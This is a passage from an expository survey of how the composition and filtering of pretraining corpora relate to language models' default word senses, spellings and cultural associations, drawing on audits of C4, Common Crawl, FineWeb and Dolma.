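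A developer may have good reasons to prefer the most likely answer. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that a model with confidence *p* in an answer shouldn't give it only a fraction *p* of the time, because always giving it maximizes accuracy. If 60% of users mean the animal by "bat", always describing the animal suits 60% of them, while sampling the two meanings 60/40 suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that choosing the most probable output is the right rule when only an exact match counts. For pictures of nurses or characters in stories, no single answer is correct, and the same rule leaves out the minority. An early study of GPT-2, *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022), found disproportionately high bias ratios under greedy decoding.

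The most likely token doesn't always lead to the most likely meaning. If the animal's 60% were split equally between two opening words and the equipment's 40% all fell on one, greedy decoding would choose the equipment. Greedy decoding can also have little effect on a default over a longer text. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write stories about people in 60 occupations, and greedy decoding raised the overall share of female protagonists only from 79% to 82%. That average could hide larger shifts in opposite directions for individual occupations.

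The same researchers found a much stronger effect in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in blank positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its default method proposes a word for each blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities, so it discards less likely words more often. They estimate that this alone makes an option with a 40% probability appear only 22% of the time. The order in which LLaDA fills the blanks shifts the output further toward men. For stories about a manager, the model gave a female protagonist a probability of 66%, but only 21% of the stories had one. Raising the temperature hardly helped. An even source mix would therefore not guarantee even output from such a model.

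### Where the formula can fail

The formula assumes that a model has room to learn every pattern in proportion to its frequency. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which this assumption failed. Models with 70 million parameters were trained on educational web text mixed with invented biographies. They memorized almost none of the biographies when these made up 25% of the mix or less, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the models had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

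Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity lowers its total loss most by learning whatever reduces loss most per unit of capacity, so a fact has to recur often enough to compete with the patterns in the rest of the web text. The minimum frequency falls as models grow. In their measurements, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. The main senses of "bat" are probably far more frequent than any large model requires, but a model could fail to learn a sense that appears only in one small source.

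Two sources with the same token share can also have different effects. When Gu and colleagues discarded half of a set of Wikipedia biographies but kept biographies at 10% of the training mix, each remaining one appeared more often, and the model learned four times as many facts. The formula doesn't account for this effect of repetition, since ten copies of one shop listing add as much to *q*ᵣ as ten different listings. Repetition may help a model memorize the listing without teaching it how other shops use the word, so the copies could influence the default less than ten different listings would.

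Tokenization can also distort the result, because a sense that usually takes more tokens to express may receive less probability than its frequency warrants. In Krestnikov's test with the consistent false rule, the wrong solutions were on average about half a token shorter than the correct ones. The smallest model gave the correct solutions 43.5% of the probability, but 46.7% on problems where both solutions had the same length.

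## Audits of what web crawls contain and how it is changing

Predicting a default reading from a source mix requires knowing the mix, but the companies behind the best-known models keep theirs private, so researchers audit corpora that anyone can download. They have sorted the text by website, topic, format, register and language, and a kind of page that looks rare under one scheme can look common under another.

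### Websites

Google's C4 was one of the first corpora to get a detailed audit. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared it with all the English pages in the 2019 snapshot it came from. Those pages contained 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4's filters kept 156 billion of them, or about 11%.

Part of that loss came from C4's obscenity rule. It removed 8% of the pages that survived the other filters but 21% of their tokens, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a word on the blocklist. The rule disproportionately removed text in African American English as well as LGBTQ+ pages.

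Google Patents supplied more tokens than any other website, and a second patent site made the top ten. Wikipedia, large newspapers and publishers of scientific papers also ranked high, but the top 25 had little in common with the 25 most visited websites. Patents use some ordinary words in unusual ways: "said" often means "previously mentioned", and an "embodiment" is a version of an invention. A large amount of patent text could shift a model's associations for such words, even though nobody chose to include it. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, and Google machine-translates these patents when no English version exists.

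About 51% of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. India, Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines each have tens of millions of English speakers, but India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and the other three had 0.1% or less. Server location only roughly indicates where a page's author is, since companies elsewhere often rent American servers, but the high American share is consistent with the dominance of American spellings in web corpora.

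Dodge and colleagues also compared an association across sources, which few audits do. They counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2% of these words were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles. The tone around these two words in a corpus therefore depends partly on which news organizations supply the text.

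Later tools made it practical to search much larger corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar and colleagues, 2024) used one of these tools to study duplicates, toxic text and personal information.

### Topics, formats and registers

Wettig and colleagues measured the shares of their 24 topics and 24 formats in 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text that had already been through basic filtering and deduplication. They had a large language model label about 80,000 pages, trained two small classifiers on those labels, and ran the classifiers on the full text. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5% of the time and its format label 91.8% of the time. These figures exclude the harder pages and measure agreement with another model, not with people.

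Tokens were spread fairly evenly across topics. Entertainment was the largest, at 8.1% of tokens, followed by politics (7.9%), finance and business (7.5%), and sports and fitness (7.3%). The spread across formats was much less even. Personal blogs supplied 22.9% of tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, and comment sections 8.3%. Knowledge articles, which include Wikipedia, supplied 3.6%. If a word appeared at the same rate in blogs and news articles, blogs would have about two and a half times as much influence on its predominant sense.

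The product page figure is further evidence that CORE's 1.6% for persuasive pages is too low for a crawl, although CORE counted pages instead of tokens.

For registers, the most detailed figures come from the deduplicated English part of HPLT's second version. Myntti and colleagues list roughly how many tokens carry each label:

| Register | Typical pages | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | Wikis, information sites | 695 |
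| Narrative | News, blogs | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | Advertisements, commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | Opinion pieces, sermons | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | Forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | Machine-translated pages | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | Recipes, instructions | 100 |
| Spoken | Interviews, speeches | 32 |
| Lyrical | Song lyrics, poems | 20 |

The labels overlap, so these numbers are not shares of a whole. The label for descriptions of a thing or person is supposed to be a subdivision of informational description, but it covers 781 billion tokens, more than the parent label. The table still allows rough comparisons. For example, informational description has about 22 times as many tokens as the spoken register.

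Machine-translated text accounts for almost as many tokens as forum discussion. Translation software has to choose one English word where several would fit, so it has defaults of its own. A model trained on its output could learn some of those defaults.

### Languages

The exact share of English in Common Crawl depends on how one counts pages in two languages. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) counted each record by the first language tag Common Crawl gives it, and found that 45% of records were in English and 5% in Chinese. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted bilingual pages separately and estimated that in August 2026, 36% of pages with a reasonable amount of text were only in English, 25% were in English and at least one other language, and 37% had no English.

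The mix of topics also varies by language. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) found that Romanian web text had much less about science, mathematics and technology than English web text, and more about business and food. The study used a different classifier for each language, which could account for some of the difference. If the difference is real, a word and its translation could have different default associations because people put different things online in each language, even if they use the two words in the same way.

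Chinese is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues took a 1% sample of the Chinese text in one crawl from each year between 2021 and 2026. They trained a tokenizer on each sample to find common character strings, then used a language model and web search results to sort the strings into categories. Adult content made up 25% of the total in 2021, 56% in 2023, 28% in 2024 and 69% in 2026.

These percentages cover only tokens with at least three Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, while pornographic sites repeat long stock phrases, so the share of adult content in all Chinese text is probably much lower. One crawl a year is also too few to tell a trend from a fluctuation.

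Some of the strings are ordinary phrases with a second meaning. "Old driver" (老司机) can describe an experienced driver, but it is also slang for someone who knows where to find pornography. The method gives each string a single category, so it counts every "old driver" as adult content, even on a page about trucks. The audit therefore can't show which meaning is more common, though it does identify a kind of page that could change this.

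Cleaning makes a large difference. By the same measure, adult content, gambling and similar material made up 83% of the Chinese part of OSCAR, a lightly filtered multilingual corpus, but less than 1% of each of five corpora that developers had built specifically for Chinese. "Old driver" still appeared in at least eight of the study's 11 corpora, so some of the clean ones contained it too.

### How quality filters change the mix

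Filters remove most of the text in a crawl before a model is trained on it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the filtering rules behind RefinedWeb, a popular web corpus, kept 13% of a small pool of about 670 million tokens. Filters this strict can change the mix of sources a great deal if they remove some kinds of page more often than others.

Many pipelines then add a classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a small set of documents they consider good and train a classifier to distinguish them from ordinary crawled pages. The classifier scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep the highest-scoring fraction. "Quality" here means resemblance to the chosen documents, so choosing different documents can change the mix.

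Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. As examples of good text, they used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They contrasted these with 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl text. The resulting classifier distinguished the two groups with 92% accuracy.

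They then ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Because all the articles came from the same kind of publication, the researchers could look for the effects of topic, style and location. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the classifier's estimated probability that a piece was high quality depended on several features:

- Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher.
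- A first- or second-person pronoun lowered the score by 5 points.
- Doubling the length raised it by 9 points.

First- and second-person pronouns help move a text toward the involved end of Biber's Dimension 1. A filter that selects against them therefore shifts a corpus somewhat toward dense, informational writing, even within one type of publication.

Newspapers from schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas also got higher scores, but each effect was small. Doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by 1 point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and neighborhood characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

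The scores had little to do with other measures of quality. Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference in scores between articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction. For essays from an English test for foreign learners, scores depended far more on the assigned topic than on the examiner's grade, and essays about advertising scored especially high.

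School newspapers are a narrow sample. Two years later, a much larger study, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), tested ten filters on pages from 10.3 million websites that each had a page describing their owner. The researchers used these descriptions to infer each site's subject, location and, for individuals, occupation, then checked how the filters treated one other page from each site.

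Filtering rules from Gopher, a Google DeepMind model, removed 40% of the pages from online stores and 47% from fashion sites, but only 19% from legal sites. The rules check features such as length, repetition and whether a page contains common words like "the" and "of". A listing such as "Maple, 33 inches, free postage" contains none of these common words, whereas almost any paragraph of a legal article contains several.

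Language identification had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the 10% of pages that a standard classifier scored as least English, they removed 20% of online stores' pages. Many of the low-scoring pages listed product names or specifications. Language filtering also affects regions differently. One language classifier was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified names as foreign words and partly because some pages were in two languages.

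The pages chosen as good examples also affected what a filter kept. Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages and checked which subjects did better than average. A classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites. One trained on Wikipedia alone kept 26% of the pages from research and university sites. The study tested each filter separately, but developers usually apply several in a row, which could strengthen or cancel these effects.

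For FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext, Wettig and colleagues measured how far the mix shifts when each filter keeps roughly the best-scoring 15% of a corpus. The figures are percentages of tokens:

| Category | Before | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs (format) | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages (format) | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| News articles (format) | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
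| Comment sections (format) | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles (format) | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Sports and fitness (topic) | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Food and dining (topic) | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Product pages have about three times as many tokens as knowledge articles before filtering, but knowledge articles have almost four times as many as product pages after FineWeb-Edu filtering. If each format kept using "bat" at the same rate and in the same senses, FineWeb-Edu would increase the ratio of encyclopedic to commercial uses about 12-fold, and DCLM-fasttext about 8-fold. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because a filter may keep an unusual selection of product pages.

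Filters treat sport differently. The GPT-3 filter scored pieces about sport much higher than pieces about food, but FineWeb-Edu cuts sport's share by about 80% and food's by about 60%. A developer who chooses between these filters by benchmark scores also changes how often the corpus mentions bats in the sporting sense.

### Websites that block crawlers

Website owners have also been changing the mix by using a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but two recent studies found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. OpenAI announced in August 2023 that GPTBot, its crawler for training data, would follow these files, and website owners have since targeted other AI companies' crawlers as well.

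*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) draws on the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. In August and September 2025, 10.6% of these sites fully blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Among the thousand most visited sites, 25% blocked GPTBot. The rate was above 14% for news and politics sites and for entertainment sites, but only 4% for shops. If crawlers continue to obey these files, the share of shops in unfiltered crawls should grow somewhat relative to that of newspapers.

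The differences within news are much larger. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, had ratings for 3,668 of them. Of the outlets it considers politically neutral, 58% blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The rate was 55% for outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 3.7% for those rated low. Each outlet counts equally in these percentages, whether it is a local paper or the BBC.

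A second rating covers about 15,200 websites of all kinds and is based on the party registration of American Twitter users who shared links to each site. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a site hyperpartisan if its audience leans strongly toward one party. About 7% of hyperpartisan sites on each side blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of sites with a more balanced audience. In September 2022, before GPTBot existed, about 3% of each group blocked Common Crawl.

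By this second rating, hyperpartisan sites supplied 27.7% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. The paper doesn't specify whether the total includes unrated sites. It also reports larger increases for a different rating or different periods, so the size of the change is uncertain. Other things also changed between 2020 and 2025, and the researchers don't claim that blocking caused the increase.

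The label "hyperpartisan" is also broad, and apparently covers universities and churches when one party's supporters share most of the links to them. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning group included "student" with "Yale" and "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency. "Jesus" with "God" was typical of the right-leaning group.

The paper also examined associations. The researchers took five million sentences from each group of sites in a 2025 release of FineWeb and looked for words that appear alongside a given term more often on hyperpartisan sites than on balanced ones:

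| Term | Left-leaning audience | Right-leaning audience |
|---|---|---|
| "immigrant" | Republicans, border, detention | illegal, border, Trump |
| "transgender" | people, LGBTQ, rights | children, women, school |

These are the most distinctive words that appear with each term, though not necessarily the most common. Both groups gained share, so the change doesn't clearly favor either party's associations. More likely, it gives less weight to how balanced sites use the terms.

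More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages that sites now block its crawler from collecting. A corpus that relied only on new crawls would lose these tokens, so including old crawls hides part of the change. However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the share of FineWeb tokens that met FineWeb-Edu's educational standard rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterward. A developer who monitored only that share would see an improvement and might not notice that the sources had changed.

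Blocking can also make one company's source mix differ from another's. For example, The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde allow OpenAI's crawlers because of licensing agreements but block other popular AI crawlers.

According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that terms of service restrict 45% of C4, while robots.txt files restrict 5%. But terms of service are written for people and crawlers don't check them, so these terms would change the source mix only if developers chose to honor them or a court required it.

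### Pages written by AI

Language models now write a growing part of the web that later models learn from. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Programs that detect AI writing make mistakes, so the researchers estimated the rate of false alarms using pages from before 2022, when language models wrote almost nothing on the web, and the rate of misses using texts of known origin.

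After these corrections, about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The growth has been uneven:

- **Language:** 33% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17% of pages without any English.
- **Type of address:** The figure was 29.5% for .com addresses and about 6% for both .edu and .gov.
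- **Links:** It was 12% for the sites that other important sites link to most and 27.5% for those they link to least.

About 79% of the increase came from the less connected part of the web, which consists mostly of sites run by small businesses, local organizations and individuals. Adjusting for language, page length and similar differences barely changed the pattern.

These figures count pages, so AI's share of tokens could be higher or lower. They also count pages that a model only edited the same as pages it wrote from scratch, although an edited page may keep most of its author's word choices.

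AI text could reinforce existing defaults, but probably not all of them equally. When someone asks a model for a page about baseball bats, the model's default reading of "bat" hardly matters because the request specifies which kind is meant. The request is less likely to specify which spelling to use or what sort of person appears in an example. Those choices come from the model's defaults, and a later model trained on that page could learn them as if they were common human usage.

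Filters could strengthen or weaken this effect. DCLM-fasttext scores text like GPT-4's more highly, so it may keep AI-written pages more often than human-written ones. The 24% figure is for the crawl before any such filtering, so the share in a finished training corpus could be quite different.

### From composition to defaults

Open corpora may be a poor guide to commercial models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes the origins of pretraining data as often opaque. Lucy and colleagues noted in 2024 that prominent commercial models often lack the documentation needed to study how their filters behave. Leading laboratories can run their own crawlers, license newspapers and repeat some sources more often than others, and any of these choices would change the mix. OpenAI described GPT-3's training data but did not identify where the books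 came from.

Complete figures for the source mix would not be enough to predict a model's default reading of a word, because the audits of topics, formats and registers don't count word senses. An audit might show that product pages supply 11.5% of tokens, but someone would still have to count how often "bat" is used in each of its senses on those pages.

An audit also measures what a model was exposed to, not what it learned. Dodge and colleagues came closest to connecting the two when they tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on one that Google had trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that required it to choose between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. Its bias was among the strongest for "Jewish", which it favored, and "Arab", which it disfavored, and this matched the difference in tone that they had found in C4. But the match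 is weak evidence that C4 caused the bias, because it covers only two words in one corpus and one model, and the model had also been trained further on other data.

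## Matching corpus counts to model output

Dodge and colleagues found a match between C4 and a model's bias based on two words. Later researchers have compared corpora with models across hundreds or thousands of words and names. They count how often a form, a meaning or a pairing occurs in a corpus, measure what a model does when it has to choose, and check whether the two agree. Studies of gender and occupation can use this method too, but this section covers regional English, two verbs with two senses each, national food and clothing, and Arabic names.

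### American and British English

Regional spelling is convenient to study because a program can count "color" and "colour" without working out what either word means. Nayeem and Rafiei assembled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. In 1,538 of the pairs the forms differ in spelling, and in the other 275 they are different words, such as "elevator" and "lift". The researchers then counted both forms of each pair in six public pretraining corpora:

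| Corpus | Contents | American share of spelling pairs (%) | American share of vocabulary pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus | Unpublished novels | 87 | 75 |
| RefinedWeb | Web pages | 77 | 68 |
| Dolma (sample) | Web pages, books, papers, code, forums | 77 | 68 |
| RedPajama (sample) | Similar mixture | 76 | 66 |
| C4 | Web pages | 75 | 67 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 73 | 61 |

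The source makes some difference, since the share of American spellings is 14 points higher in the novels than in Wikipedia. But American spellings are the majority in all six corpora, so no mixture of them could make British spellings the majority. A developer who wanted an even split would have to add British text from elsewhere. If that text used American spellings 10% of the time (an invented figure), it would have to supply about 38% of all the spelling choices in a corpus that was otherwise like C4.

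The vocabulary counts are less reliable. "Lift", "flat" and "torch" are British words for an elevator, an apartment and a flashlight, but Americans also lift boxes and buy flat screens, and the program counts those uses as British. This may be part of why the American lead is smaller in vocabulary. For one dataset, the researchers dropped the pair "mail" and "post" because "post" usually meant a post on a website.

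American forms are also more common in post-training data. They made up 76% of 28.9 million occurrences across 21 public datasets of instructions, conversations and preference ratings, and between 65% and 90% in individual datasets.

To test whether models also assign higher probability to American forms, the researchers used the surprisal test described earlier, with sentences such as "The word is colour." They tested the pretrained and post-trained versions of five small open models. When the British and American versions of a sentence had the same number of tokens, the British version's average surprisal per token was 0.19 to 0.30 higher in the pretrained models. If surprisal is measured with natural logarithms, a gap of 0.2 per token makes the American version of a five-token sentence about 2.7 times as probable. That is close to the 3-to-1 ratio of American to British spellings in C4,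 although many of the test sentences were probably longer than five tokens.

The gap was larger in the post-trained version of all five models, and in StableLM it nearly doubled. This fits the American lean of the post-training datasets, but the companies also changed many other things between the two versions.

Every model in this test assigned higher surprisal to the British version in every pair of sentences. If the models had copied the corpus counts word by word, a few British forms should have had lower surprisal, because pairs like "catalog" and "catalogue" are fairly balanced in the corpora. The equal-length rule may have excluded those pairs. Comparing each word's share in the corpus with its surprisal gap would test the frequency explanation much better than comparing averages.

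### Scoring whole answers

Most sentences contain none of the 1,813 pairs, so Nayeem and Rafiei scored whole answers with the book-based method mentioned earlier, which also picks up differences such as "on the weekend" and "at the weekend". Each sequence of two to five words counts as evidence for the variety in which it is more common:

evidence = |log₂(*A* / *B*)| × |*A* − *B*| / (*A* + *B*)

*A* and *B* are the sequence's frequencies in American and British books. A sequence four times as common in American books as in British ones counts 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for American English. If it also contains a word from the list of pairs, the program multiplies this by 1.5. A text scores as American if its American evidence totals more than its British evidence.

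In a test on 1,500 short news passages, half from HuffPost and half from the BBC's coverage of England, the score correctly classified 93% as American or British. The reported figures imply that it misclassified about 10% of the BBC passages and 4% of the HuffPost passages. The two outlets cover different subjects in different styles, which may have made the task easier.

Ten models were then asked to answer 600 questions in "English", using 50 words for each answer. Half the questions came from Google searches and half from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Depending on the model, 69% to 79% of the answers to the search questions and 66% to 77% of the answers to the Reddit questions scored as American. For all ten models, the share was slightly lower on the Reddit questions.

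By the same score, the six corpora are 72% to 80% American. The agreement with the models' scores is probably partly a coincidence, so it doesn't establish that the models reproduce the proportions in their training data. The models used greedy decoding, so a model that gave American forms a probability of 75% at every choice would have written American forms every time. Their lower scores suggest that many 50-word answers contain no clear regional choice, in which case the score depends on weak evidence from ordinary phrases.

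When the prompt asked for British English, the seven larger models dropped to between 42% and 51% American on the search questions and between 30% and 42% on the Reddit questions. These figures are still well above the 10% for real BBC passages. The three smallest models, including StableLM, which comes from a British company, hardly changed, staying between 63% and 70%.

### The common and rare senses of "may" and "must"

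A program can count spellings, but someone has to read a sentence to decide whether "must" expresses an obligation or a likelihood. Başar and colleagues therefore compared models with sense counts that linguists had already published. Their main test was the comparison of internal vectors described earlier. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model placed correctly when it saw the sentence without any context:

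| Model | "May": likelihood | "May": permission | "Must": obligation | "Must": likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99 | 26 | 99 | 8 |
| Pythia | 99 | 27 | 98 | 19 |
| RoBERTa | 99 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Small GPT-2, speech to children | 93 | 51 | 79 | 74 |
| Small GPT-2, Wikipedia | 98 | 60 | 77 | 76 |
| Small RoBERTa, speech to children | 86 | 91 | 70 | 80 |
| Small RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 95 | 85 | 68 | 84 |

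For the verbs "must" and "may", GPT-2 and Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, put nearly every example into the sense that is more common in written English. The result for "must" is more informative because the more common sense in the test set differs from that in written English. About 60% of the test sentences with "must" express likelihood, but both models leaned strongly toward obligation, so they were not merely following the test set. For "may", likelihood is the more common sense in both the test set and written English, so the result could reflect either.

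RoBERTa avoided the problem, probably because it uses the words on both sides of a verb. GPT-2 and Pythia process text from left to right, so their vector for "must" can't reflect the words that follow it. In a sentence like "There must be a back injury", those later words settle the meaning. A left-to-right model's default sense of a word may therefore matter most near the start of a text, where there is little earlier context.

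#### What context changes

For sentences with context, the researchers used 160 examples from a neuroscience experiment, whose intended meanings 25 adults had confirmed. In one, trolls turn to stone in sunlight and a wizard figures that the dwarfs must too. In its counterpart, Snow White lives in the castle and a princess declares that the dwarfs must too. GPT-2 correctly classified at least 95% of the examples of each sense, and Pythia at least 90%.

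The 8% and 97% results for the likelihood sense of "must" come from different sentences, and much of the difference between the two sets of results may come from how those sentences are built, not from context. GPT-2 still got 88% to 95% right when the researchers deleted the opening sentence about the trolls or the castle. It got 75% to 85% right when they kept that sentence and deleted the clause about the wizard or the princess. They didn't test a version with both deleted.

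The recordings of mothers and children allow a fairer comparison, because the researchers tested the same sentences with and without up to five earlier remarks by adults. Adding those remarks raised GPT-2's accuracy on the likelihood sense of "must" from 26% to 75% and lowered its accuracy on obligation from 80% to 69%, so the model no longer favored obligation, at least for this verb. "May" was an exception to the general pattern. Without the earlier remarks, GPT-2 got only 27% of its likelihood uses right and 60% of its permission uses, the opposite of what we would expect from written English. With only 32 examples of "may", this could easily be chance.

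The surprisal results were different. Even with full context, the larger models assigned lower surprisal to "may" in the likelihood stories and to "must" in the obligation stories. They could apparently distinguish a word's senses and still assign the word a higher probability in one sense than in the other. However, the stories in each pair use different verbs, such as "assures" and "worries", and most of the difference in surprisal disappeared when the researchers removed the clause containing that verb. The models may have learned which verbs tend to come before "may" and "must" rather than a preference for one sense.

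#### Models trained on speech to children

Comparing the small models in the table is the closest we can get to testing the effect of source. Two were trained on about 5 million words of American speech to children, and two on the same amount of Wikipedia. Children hear "may" more often for permission and "must" more often for likelihood, so the first two models should have reversed the usual preference.

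The models' results didn't consistently match the predictions. As predicted, the small RoBERTa trained on speech to children did better on permission "may" and likelihood "must". But the one trained on Wikipedia also did better on likelihood "must", and by a wider margin, while the small GPT-2 trained on speech to children did worse on both. Surprisal showed no clear preference for either sense of either verb in any of the four models.

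This is weak evidence against an effect of source. On the stories about dwarfs, several of the small models did no better than chance, so their training data probably had too few examples for them to learn the two senses. The expected reversal was also less certain for "may" than for "must".

Nobody counted word senses in the training text of any of the seven models. The researchers explain that labeling enough examples by hand would be prohibitively expensive, and that automatic labeling would rely on the kind of model they were testing. They assumed that GPT-2's training text resembles written American English in general. This is plausible for web pages written as prose, but much less certain for the forums and comment sections in a crawl.

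### Food and clothing from 110 cultures

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because anyone can search its training corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and similar ones about what the neighbor was wearing. For each topic, they collected 300 completions for each of 110 cultures, mostly countries, and used another model to list the foods and garments mentioned.

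The prompt identifies the person as Japanese but doesn't specify what they eat. The model could answer "miso soup", which is associated with Japan in Dolma, or "rice", which would be plausible for nearly any nationality.

The researchers then searched Dolma for documents that could have taught the model each link. A document had to pass one of two tests:

- The culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the longest stretch that OLMo reads at once, and the document mentions that culture at least as often as all the others combined.
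- They appear within two sentences of each other, and the document mentions that culture at least half as often as all the others combined.

Next, for each culture for which the model had produced the item, they divided the number of such documents by the number of all documents containing the item. They then looked for cultures with unusually high ratios. India stands out for biryani, but no culture does for roast turkey. A culture more than 2.6 standard deviations above the average counted as having a "memorized" link to the item. They used a simpler rule for items that the model produced for fewer than five cultures, because averages over so few cases are unstable.

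| | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Different items in the answers | 2,370 | 1,002 |
| Items with a memorized link | 46% | 26% |
| Answers with a memorized item for that culture | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a generic item | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Answers with an item memorized for another culture | about 11% | about 4% |

The second row counts each item once, whether OLMo produced it once or a thousand times, so it doesn't show how often the model draws on what it has read about a country. Specific items are rare in the answers. The researchers call an item generic if the model produced it for at least half of the 110 cultures. Only 98 foods qualify, including chicken, rice and meat, but they dominate the answers.

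#### Do common items crowd out specific ones?

The researchers attribute this to frequency. Almost all the generic garments, such as jeans and shirts, appear at least a thousand times as often in Dolma as the garments with memorized links. The model tended to produce a generic item for more cultures the further its frequency exceeded that of the specific ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food.

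Cultures mentioned in more documents also had more memorized items, with a correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Ninety-seven cultures had at least one memorized food, but only 45 had a memorized garment. About 42% of the dinners OLMo gave Mexican neighbors were memorized items, compared with none of the dinners it gave Trinidadian neighbors.

OLMo tended to attribute other cultures' food to cultures rarely mentioned in Dolma, and these items came mostly from frequently mentioned cultures. In a clothing example, OLMo put South Koreans in kimonos. Documents that mention Japan, South Korea and kimonos together were typically about fashion, art and weddings. A model trained on documents that place two countries in the same setting may transfer an item from one to the other.

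It is harder to show that generic items crowd out specific ones. People in most countries eat chicken and wear shirts, so an accurate model would also produce those items for many cultures. The definition of "generic" depends only on how many cultures an item appears for, so "rice" counts as generic in an answer about Japan even if thousands of documents in Dolma connect the two. The United States is one of the most frequently mentioned cultures, yet about 96% of its garments were generic. Jeans are a reasonable guess for an American neighbor, but they can't count as specifically American because the model also produces them for many other cultures.

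The label "memorized" also has limits. Li and colleagues considered only items that the model had produced, so they couldn't count the strong links in Dolma that it never expressed. Nor did anyone remove the relevant documents and retrain OLMo. Still, in a survey of 257 people born in eight of the countries and living in the United States, participants' judgments of which items were typical of their culture matched the labels fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food. The mismatches included the business suit, which Dolma links to Japan although it isn't a traditional Japanese garment.

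### Arabic names that are also ordinary words

These results suggest that the more often a corpus mentions something, the more strongly a model associates it with the right context. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) reports a large class of exceptions. Naous and Xu collected 58,086 names of places, people, dishes, drinks, sports clubs and places of worship, most of them Arab or Western, in Arabic and English. They also collected 367 contexts, based on real social media posts, where the names would fit.

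In one test, a model read a post and had to pick out a name in it, such as the name of a town. Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, found 96% of Western place names in Arabic posts but only 81% of Arab ones. In English translations of the same posts, it found nearly all of both. For authors and drinks, however, the model did slightly better with Arab names than with Western ones in the Arabic posts.

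This test measures recognition, while a second test comes closer to measuring default associations. The researchers took posts in which only an Arab name would make sense, left a blank for the name, and compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western names. In English, models gave the Western name a higher probability in roughly 15% to 30% of comparisons for people and places. In Arabic, they did so more often in almost every category.

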